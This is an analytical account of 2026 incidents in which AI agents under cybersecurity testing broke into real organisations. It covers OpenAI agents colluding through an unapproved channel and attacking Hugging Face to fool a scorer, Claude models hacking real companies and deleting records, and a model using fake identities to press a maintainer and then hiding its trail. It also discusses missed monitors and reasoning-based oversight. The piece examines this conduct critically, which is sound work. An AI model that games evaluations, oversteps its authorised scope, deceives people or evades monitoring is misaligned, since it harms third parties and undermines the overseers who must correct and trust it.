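Hugging Face published first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model had powered the system. It referred throughout to an "attacker", who had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a freely available model with no restrictions, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. This framed the incident as misuse, which was a sensible guess. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote on X that it had suspected a frontier lab, but the disclosure did not mention this.

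On 21 July, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models. The title of its post presented the two companies as partners dealing with a "security incident". OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, and had gone to "extreme lengths" to achieve "a rather narrow testing goal". The main lesson it drew was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It mentioned alignment only in the last of five planned actions, and ended the post by quoting Delangue's thanks to OpenAI for its collaboration.

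"Hyperfocused" is a mild word for breaking into another company. It presents the fault as too much focus, a quality OpenAI normally wants.

OpenAI's short July updates changed the description of the model mainly responsible. On 21 July OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to reach customers. On 28 July OpenAI called it "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. OpenAI added that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That was accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model it had named, was already on the market. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, took this to mean that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face were intended for public release, which was untrue and not what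 OpenAI had written. On 29 July OpenAI named the outside organisations it was working with: the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI published its long account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The company wrote that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It also acknowledged the possibility of "real loss of control" and said the incident "should never have occurred".

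| Date | Statement | Main model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Unknown | An attacker ran an autonomous agent system |
| 21 July | OpenAI | "An even more capable pre-release model" | "Hyperfocused" models pursued a narrow test goal |
| 28 July | OpenAI | "An internal-only research prototype" | No new explanation |
| 26 August | OpenAI | An "internal-only research model" | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and weak escalation |

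OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "warning shot" from its critics, knowingly or not. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to slow down, had used it in an Associated Press story five weeks earlier. But Soares was arguing against making models any smarter, while OpenAI paused its largest planned training run to test its safeguards and clearly meant to continue afterwards. The phrase fits either remedy, which may be why both used it.

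OpenAI was also less dramatic in the 37-page technical report it released the same day. In the introduction, OpenAI described the models' actions as "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Someone who read only the introduction would understand the incident in something close to the fault frame.

### Whose word "rogue" was

Many people heard about the breach from headlines that attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, such as Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) and BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* (2026). In the AP's *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) wrote that the company had "blamed rogue AI models". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presented the idea as a confession.

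OpenAI's post of 21 July and its July updates do not use the words "rogue" or "escape". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, just below its headline. Altman did not use "rogue" in that statement either, and referred instead to "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

Still, the reporters had some basis for the word "rogue". OpenAI's description of the break-in attributes nearly every action to the models, which "identified" and "exploited" weaknesses, "inferred" where solutions might be, and looked for secret information to "cheat the evaluation". "Rogue" is a fair summary if it means that the models did something their developer had not intended, but not if readers take it to mean that they rebelled. Readers who see "OpenAI says" also have no reason to suspect that a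 journalist chose the word.

Other outlets described the same evidence differently. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) did not use the word "rogue", though it did describe an escape. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the models had acted "inadvertently". That word is as much an interpretation as "rogue", and probably a worse one, because the models were trying to get in, even if OpenAI may have made a mistake.

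The attribution soon disappeared. On 23 July, a day after its first story, the BBC ran another, whose headline is preserved in the University of Hong Kong's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says it is 'a wake-up call'* (2026). The headline used "rogue" as its own description of the models, and the OECD's incident monitor and several states' lawsuits against OpenAI later did the same.

### What METR and Redwood found

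METR studies what AI agents can do and how they misbehave, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that nobody can fully trust. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days, unpaid, at OpenAI's offices examining the models' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the attack to impossible tasks.

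OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own ExploitGym task and supposed to work alone. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done that way. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

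OpenAI's figures support this explanation. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This motive was unexpected, because OpenAI had written in July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, and Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that they did it "in order to cheat on an evaluation". The agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any task within hours of making contact, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and would fail them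 for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their results.

This account is worse than the one OpenAI gave in July. The agents already had the answers and were trying to hide how they got them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reasonably called the attack a cover-up, and "hyperfocused on finding a solution" no longer describes it well. OpenAI only partly corrected this in August. It still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, then explained further down that most of the agents already had the right answer.

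However, the agents' target was the scorer. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to mislead humans.

The investigation had limits that matter for the question of blame. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of these, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. It's a good question, but its likely answer puts part of the cause in a test that other people designed. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they flag, nothing important to their conclusions is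 missing.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the work on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They caught it making errors and worried that it painted an "overly charitable picture" of the agents it was reading about. Their account of the broad sequence of events is probably reliable, since they could check it against the messages, but their finer claims about what the agents wanted deserve more caution.

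### Four readings

In July, people argued about the breach with very little evidence. The August reports make it possible to see who was closer to the truth.

Several security experts thought the models had done as they were told. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University compared the models to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and finds one in the park because somebody left the gate open. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport argued that ExploitGym systems exist to hack.

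The comparison with the dog now looks weak. The agents had instructions to use one specified flaw and a warning that other approaches would fail. Some also recognised a boundary in their recorded reasoning. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical". Higgins objects that agents called "rogue" have done something unexpected but not restricted, but that objection does not hold for this incident.

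"Specification gaming" is still an accurate term for most of what happened, but it is a form of misalignment, so the term is less reassuring than its users sometimes suppose. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the models were rogue in that they did something clearly unintended, but that they had no malicious goals of their own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it was told, but concludes that attempts to downplay "a misaligned AI going rogue" miss the point. Hobbhahn and Woodward disagree mainly about what to call the models' behaviour.

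Others saw a loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the breach a "wake-up call" in the AP's story. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists it as the first indication of that risk. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The August evidence also supports this view. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which goes beyond taking a shortcut on an exam. However, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day an alert drew its attention to them. For the eight days before that, the agents were hard to control mainly because nobody knew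 what they were doing.

Many of the July critics blamed the test environment. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick, a law professor, concluded that the models got out because "someone left the door open." Gina Neff of Cambridge University told the BBC, in a story reprinted by Hiru News, that OpenAI did not seem to have built a secure enough sandbox.

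Klonick's phrase was too strong for the evidence available in July, since OpenAI had tested the environment and did not know about its weaknesses. By August there was a better case for negligence. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous plans, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that version using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may be optimistic. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

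OpenAI explained in July that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. That justifies switching off a filter that refuses hacking requests, but it doesn't justify running the test without an alarm, because monitoring a model doesn't limit what it can do.

The last reading was that OpenAI was showing off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that investors take a story about dangerous models to mean that the models are powerful, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge told the BBC that OpenAI was "playing catch-up" with Anthropic, whose Mythos model had become known for hacking. Klonick noted that the remedy also promoted OpenAI's products, because Hugging Face joined a programme that gives defenders access to OpenAI's cyber models. Klonick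 called this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for warnings that accept an industry's boasts and so advertise its power.

Klonick does not believe that OpenAI staged the breach, and the argument does not depend on it. OpenAI's post of 21 July included things an apology doesn't need, such as a chart of models' hacking performance and an invitation to apply for access. But Hugging Face had already gone public and told the police, so OpenAI had to write something. The breach also brought bad publicity, with Jake Williams of IANS Research asking why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. The feat may also have been less exclusive than the headlines implied. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that Tolmo's own agents already got similar results without the latest models. The fairest reading is that OpenAI could not avoid admitting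 the breach and presented it as favourably as it could. By August, it was describing missed alarms and delayed research, which made it look much less impressive.

The July breach had at least two causes, and removing either would probably have prevented it. Models that stopped when a task proved impossible would not have gone looking for Hugging Face, and a monitored test would have given OpenAI a chance to stop them. Klonick worried that the story of an overpowerful machine would push Congress towards a "kill switch" and away from audits, liability and incident reporting. That worry seems sound in one respect, because a switch would not have helped much during the days when nobody at OpenAI knew the models needed to be stopped.

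### What OpenAI knew, and when it told people

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and repairs the affected system |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
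| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

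OpenAI went public a day after it understood what had happened, which was very fast compared with Uber, which took a year to reveal its 2016 breach. That interval is a fair way to judge OpenAI's honesty. It is also fair to judge the company's attention by the roughly eight weeks between the first warning signs and the disclosure.

OpenAI's July post gave no dates. It said that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally," just before it credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. There was an internal alert on 19 July, but as this table shows, it came eight days after the agents first got in and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. A reader in July would naturally have assumed that OpenAI had caught its own models during the attack. Like Cruise's line about a car that "came to a complete stop", the sentence was accurate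 about one moment but misleading about the event as a whole.

The post also left out everything before July. Nothing suggests that its writers knew about the earlier warnings and hid them. OpenAI explains in the technical report that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' channel or understand its significance, although responders had identified it on 27 June and another team had seen it in May. As at Cruise, one part of the company had information that another part needed. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, but it does not help OpenAI defend itself against claims of negligence, and neither does the fact that it restarted the tests within two days after two alerts and an outage.

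The August account corrected most of this. OpenAI supplied the dates, admitted that its monitors had not been running and blamed weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings. In the technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". In the second version, unlike the first, OpenAI concedes that somebody fell short. That wording would be more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so OpenAI deserves credit for putting it in the document more people would read.

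The admissions about May and June are also the best evidence of voluntary disclosure in this case. The breach was likely to come out whatever the law required OpenAI to report, because Hugging Face had the logs and had called in law enforcement. But only OpenAI knew about the alert that on-call staff had set aside in June. According to Axios, OpenAI had also disclosed a smaller escape on 20 July, saying it had paused another model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. That is weaker evidence of voluntary disclosure, because outsiders could see the GitHub post and OpenAI was by then investigating something far worse.

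### What the pressure produced

People in the AI industry wanted more detail than the July post gave. On 24 July, Forlini reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted "far more details", and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had asked for a detailed transcript and an account of how the models justified their behaviour to themselves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted a list of 13 points to investigate. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had put off reporters' questions the day before by citing the continuing investigation.

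OpenAI had promised further details in its first post, so criticism does not explain all of its later disclosures, though it may have affected their form. On 24 July the company promised a technical report "for everyone". On 28 July it added seven bullet points, which compared badly with the 23-page technical timeline that Hugging Face published around the same time. OpenAI did disclose in them that the models had got into four accounts on other services. Reuters reported the same day that one of the services was Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face then clarified that the models had entered a Modal customer's application, not Modal's own systems.

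On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood. Greenblatt, who had been posting questions from outside, became one of the three investigators. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI's staff revealed that the agents had been communicating since May. Three weeks later the public had two long reports and a selection of the agents' reasoning. Schulman did not get a full transcript, but Wijk and colleagues had read or processed more than a thousand transcripts.

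OpenAI's disclosure still had gaps. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues had described the instructions. OpenAI's report was also less technical than Hugging Face's. More importantly, OpenAI did not explain why a team that saw agents breaking the rules in May did not get anyone to stop them. It wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such warnings.

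According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review the investigation of each of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype that drove most of the attack, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour originated in training. METR has already compiled 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

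## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a Claude model had tried to deceive real people during one of the institute's tests.

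Anthropic built the models in both cases, including Mythos 5, which took part in both. Anthropic wrote the first account of the three break-ins, but AISI wrote the first account of the deception. Anthropic initially blamed the break-ins mostly on the set-up of its tests. By late October it was describing its model's conduct in AISI's test as "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Three break-ins nobody had noticed

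Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In the runs that went wrong, Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left a connection open.

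Claude models attacked real systems in six of these runs, about one in 23,500. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it had collected to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

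Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the victims. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed the incidents.

Anthropic had a much better chance of keeping quiet than OpenAI, which had little chance once Hugging Face had gone public. Irregular and Anthropic's own staff knew about the break-ins, but no victim was looking for the culprit. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore one of the clearest examples of a frontier developer revealing something it might have been able to hide.

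### The case for an operational failure

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it conceded that the line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic's account used the fault frame, with the fault shared between two companies.

There was good evidence for this framing. Anthropic had given the models false information about where they were and told them to attack a target. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of a test. The models kept to the task, made no deliberate attempt to escape and used only basic techniques. Checking the connection would have prevented all three break-ins.

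The same post contains evidence that fits this frame poorly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. Anthropic explained this by saying the model had assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but it reported that reasoning in only two runs, which leaves the other two unexplained.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the actual year. It did not revise that conclusion. Anthropic wrote that the lengths the model then went to "fall short of ideal behavior", which is about as mild as OpenAI's "hyperfocused".

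The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, after scanning roughly 9,000 targets and breaking into one. Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop as a cautiously hopeful sign about newer models, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

An open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why two of the three kept going after noticing signs that the companies were real.

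Anthropic ended the post by commending OpenAI for publishing, then listed four differences between the two companies' incidents, all favourable to Anthropic. It said that it had found the problem itself, that its models had used an open path while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped. Some coverage adopted the contrast. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) relayed Anthropic's view that its incidents, unlike OpenAI's, were a containment failure. A story carried by Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had "hacked into" three organisations but used "rogue models" only for OpenAI's. Another Fortune (2026) story did not make this distinction and called Anthropic the second major lab that month to disclose real-world autonomous hacks.

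### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, replaced the July explanation after about a month. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

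Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic conceded that it had been too confident in July about the models' beliefs, because its only evidence for them was the models' own statements.

| Anthropic on 30 July | Anthropic on 9 September |
|---|---|
| Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
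| The models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated | The models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it |
| The newest model stopped when it recognised a real target | That may have been luck, because the model carried on in most replays |
| Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Opus 4.7 also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

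The last row shows an omission, not a change of interpretation. Deleting a company's records is worse than reading them, and Anthropic didn't mention the deletion in July, when it called this incident the most serious in its impact. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about it then.

Anthropic reached its new view by replaying the incidents with parts of the record altered. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 one piece of evidence each from the original run, and they classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could usually recognise signs of the real internet when it had no task to finish.

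Another experiment added signs that the environment was real just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept attacking in about 45% of them, about as often as before. Only telling it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

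These results are evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, stronger evidence that the target was real should have reduced the attacks. But the results don't show that the model knew what it was doing and lied about it. Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and other AI models did much of the classifying behind these percentages.

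The fourth incident gives the fault frame some support. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic hadn't yet studied that case in depth, but a test that a model can't abort sounds like an engineering problem.

Anthropic blamed the July error on its wish to disclose quickly. It had published a week after starting the review, and the correction took another 41 days. The victims were surely better off hearing in July than waiting for the correction. But Anthropic could have disclosed just as quickly by reporting what had happened and leaving the cause open, as it did with several smaller questions.

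The first account was also wrong for a more troubling reason. Anthropic had relied on what the models wrote about their own actions, and they had mostly written that everything was simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too relied on the model's account and judged that no real harm was taking place. A company that depends on such monitors could miss incidents and so fail to disclose them.

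### What the new explanation cost, and what it bought

Anthropic took on more of the blame by calling the incidents misalignment. Irregular shared responsibility for the open connection, but only Anthropic had trained the models. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

In the August post, Anthropic also admitted to problems that outsiders could hardly have discovered and that would help a plaintiff's lawyer argue negligence. In the spring, it had been producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. During a month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding models that cheated, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspected that the flaws it missed had contributed to the incidents, though its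 September investigation found no single root cause.

However, the new explanation also gave Anthropic a much stronger argument for coordinated, verifiable limits on the pace of AI development than an open connection would have. The company used the incidents to argue for such limits in both posts. Critics who think AI companies exaggerate danger for their own benefit might see the revision as another example. But Anthropic described the experiments in detail and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, which counts against that reading.

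Outsiders have questioned how carefully both companies monitored their tests. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity before 23 July, because the company's first reply hadn't addressed the question. Anthropic had written in July that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, but someone could still have noticed strange network traffic. The question was sensible given the missed warnings at OpenAI.

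Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, the research organisation that helped examine OpenAI's breach. The terms are broader than OpenAI's. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, may interview employees about confidential matters, and has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

### An evaluator describes deception

AISI found its incident without a developer's help, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models, including 10 in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

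In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The institute wrote that it had never before seen "autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" outside a simulation without specific prompting.

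The count of 17 to two exaggerates the difference between the companies, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Counting the runs in which a model overstepped gives a fairer comparison. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs.

Unlike Anthropic in July, AISI listed causes without choosing between them. One was the agent's persistence in pursuing its goal. Another was that the instructions in some runs wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, much as impossible tasks had set off the behaviour at OpenAI. But AISI added that the instructions couldn't be the whole explanation, since agents had also overstepped in runs with proper instructions. It reported that the evidence was mixed so far on whether the model knew that its targets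 were real. Nothing AISI published in October contradicted that first account.

AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it had run the test itself. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and relied on general security monitoring, which caught the activity about three days after it began. The institute admitted all this, and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks as models improved. It also stressed that it had ended every run within an hour of the alert. As with OpenAI, the response looks worse when timed from the first attack instead of the alert.

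Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents with unrestricted network access. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice" and that AISI was right to disclose it. In the same article, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the summer's incidents together, because OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic's had network access by accident and AISI's had it by design. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said. His criticism fits the negligence frame, which applies to a government body as much as to the companies.

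Anthropic responded the same day with a statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), in which it called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents". This directed attention away from the model and toward testing methods, which were AISI's responsibility in this case.

### Who named whom

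| Date | Who went public | Developer named | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic | Three break-ins during its own tests |
| 4 August | AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| By 5 August | The Information, according to Reuters | Meta | A model that hacked another company during testing |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Anthropic | A fourth break-in, from January |
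| 9 October | Anthropic | Anthropic | Further incidents, including a false tip to the police |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Two studies of Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test |

According to Calcalist, AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with their developers. A developer that disliked its reports could presumably stop cooperating, so AISI had a reason to be tactful, but it named both companies and their models. It also included caveats that helped them, such as a note that customers cannot buy the models in the configuration it tested.

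An outside evaluator changes a developer's decision about disclosure in the same way that someone outside the company who finds a software flaw does. The evaluator has the logs, so staying silent protects nobody. The developer can still influence how the incident is explained, but another organisation has already published an explanation. However, this applies only to incidents in the evaluator's own tests, and most testing takes place inside the companies or under contracts with firms such as Irregular.

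### Two sets of replays

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. They ran different experiments but shared findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's full study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) paused the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary the model was working from, to suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Another AI system simulated everything that followed, so nobody was at risk.

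The researchers also asked the model about the maintainer. With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

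Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two of OpenAI's, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would do harm. This makes it harder to dismiss the incident as peculiar to one product, although Mythos 5 was the worst. It gave more invalid reasons than any other model for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use these assistants too. Every invalid reason the researchers found pointed towards a simulation, whereas random errors would have gone both ways.

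Anthropic's experiments seem at first to disagree with AISI's, in which edits made no difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same nine runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt.

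AISI gave the model facts about its target when the attack was nearly ready, while Anthropic inserted a worry into the model's own reasoning before the attack had started. Anthropic also tried replays from the middle and late stages, where the model stopped in 2% of cases, or 5% when the record made clear that the developers were real. Together, the results suggest that an early concern about harm can prevent such an attack, and that facts do little once the model is committed. Anthropic calls this "momentum", which is so far only a hypothesis.

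Anthropic judged the conduct severely. Besides its remark about dishonesty, it wrote that it had never seen a model manipulate real people in this way in any earlier incident or internal test. It judged the overreach slightly less serious than in Mythos 5's July break-in, because this time the model had first tried permitted methods and a mistake in AISI's instructions had made it nearly impossible to succeed with them. "Dishonesty" here refers to the model's lies to other people. Neither report settles whether the model was also deceiving itself or its readers about the simulation. AISI noted that it lacks the information about the model's training needed to confirm motivated reasoning.

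Anthropic's report is also more reassuring about newer models than AISI's. Anthropic found that its more recent models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. AISI cautioned that these models also mention more often that they may be in a test, and that they may behave better only because they suspect this. AISI had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's new model attacked outsiders more often than its two predecessors did.

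### The argument over "going rogue"

AISI called the conduct "unsanctioned", which means that nobody authorised it and leaves the model's motives open. Some journalists kept the word, including Muncaster (2026) in the headline *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Dunton (2026) also used it in a headline, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, but wrote just below that the models "went rogue". In CNN's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold called the case "the latest example of an AI model going rogue".

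Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected to the phrase that week. In a post quoted by Ahmed, he argued that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". He had also told a BBC radio programme that the agents in "the Anthropic case" were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed paired this with a remark by Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California about "accountability laundering", in which designers, deployers and customers each suggest that someone else may be responsible.

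Ahmed quotes Seth in a column about AISI's findings, but the programme airs at weekends, so Seth was probably speaking two days before AISI published. If so, "the Anthropic case" refers to the July break-ins. On the evidence available at the time, his second point is fairly strong for those break-ins, because Anthropic had told its models to attack a target and had set no limits on where they could look.

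It doesn't work for AISI's test. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to lie to a software developer, and AISI said explicitly that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In reasoning quoted by iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrote that the site it was using was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

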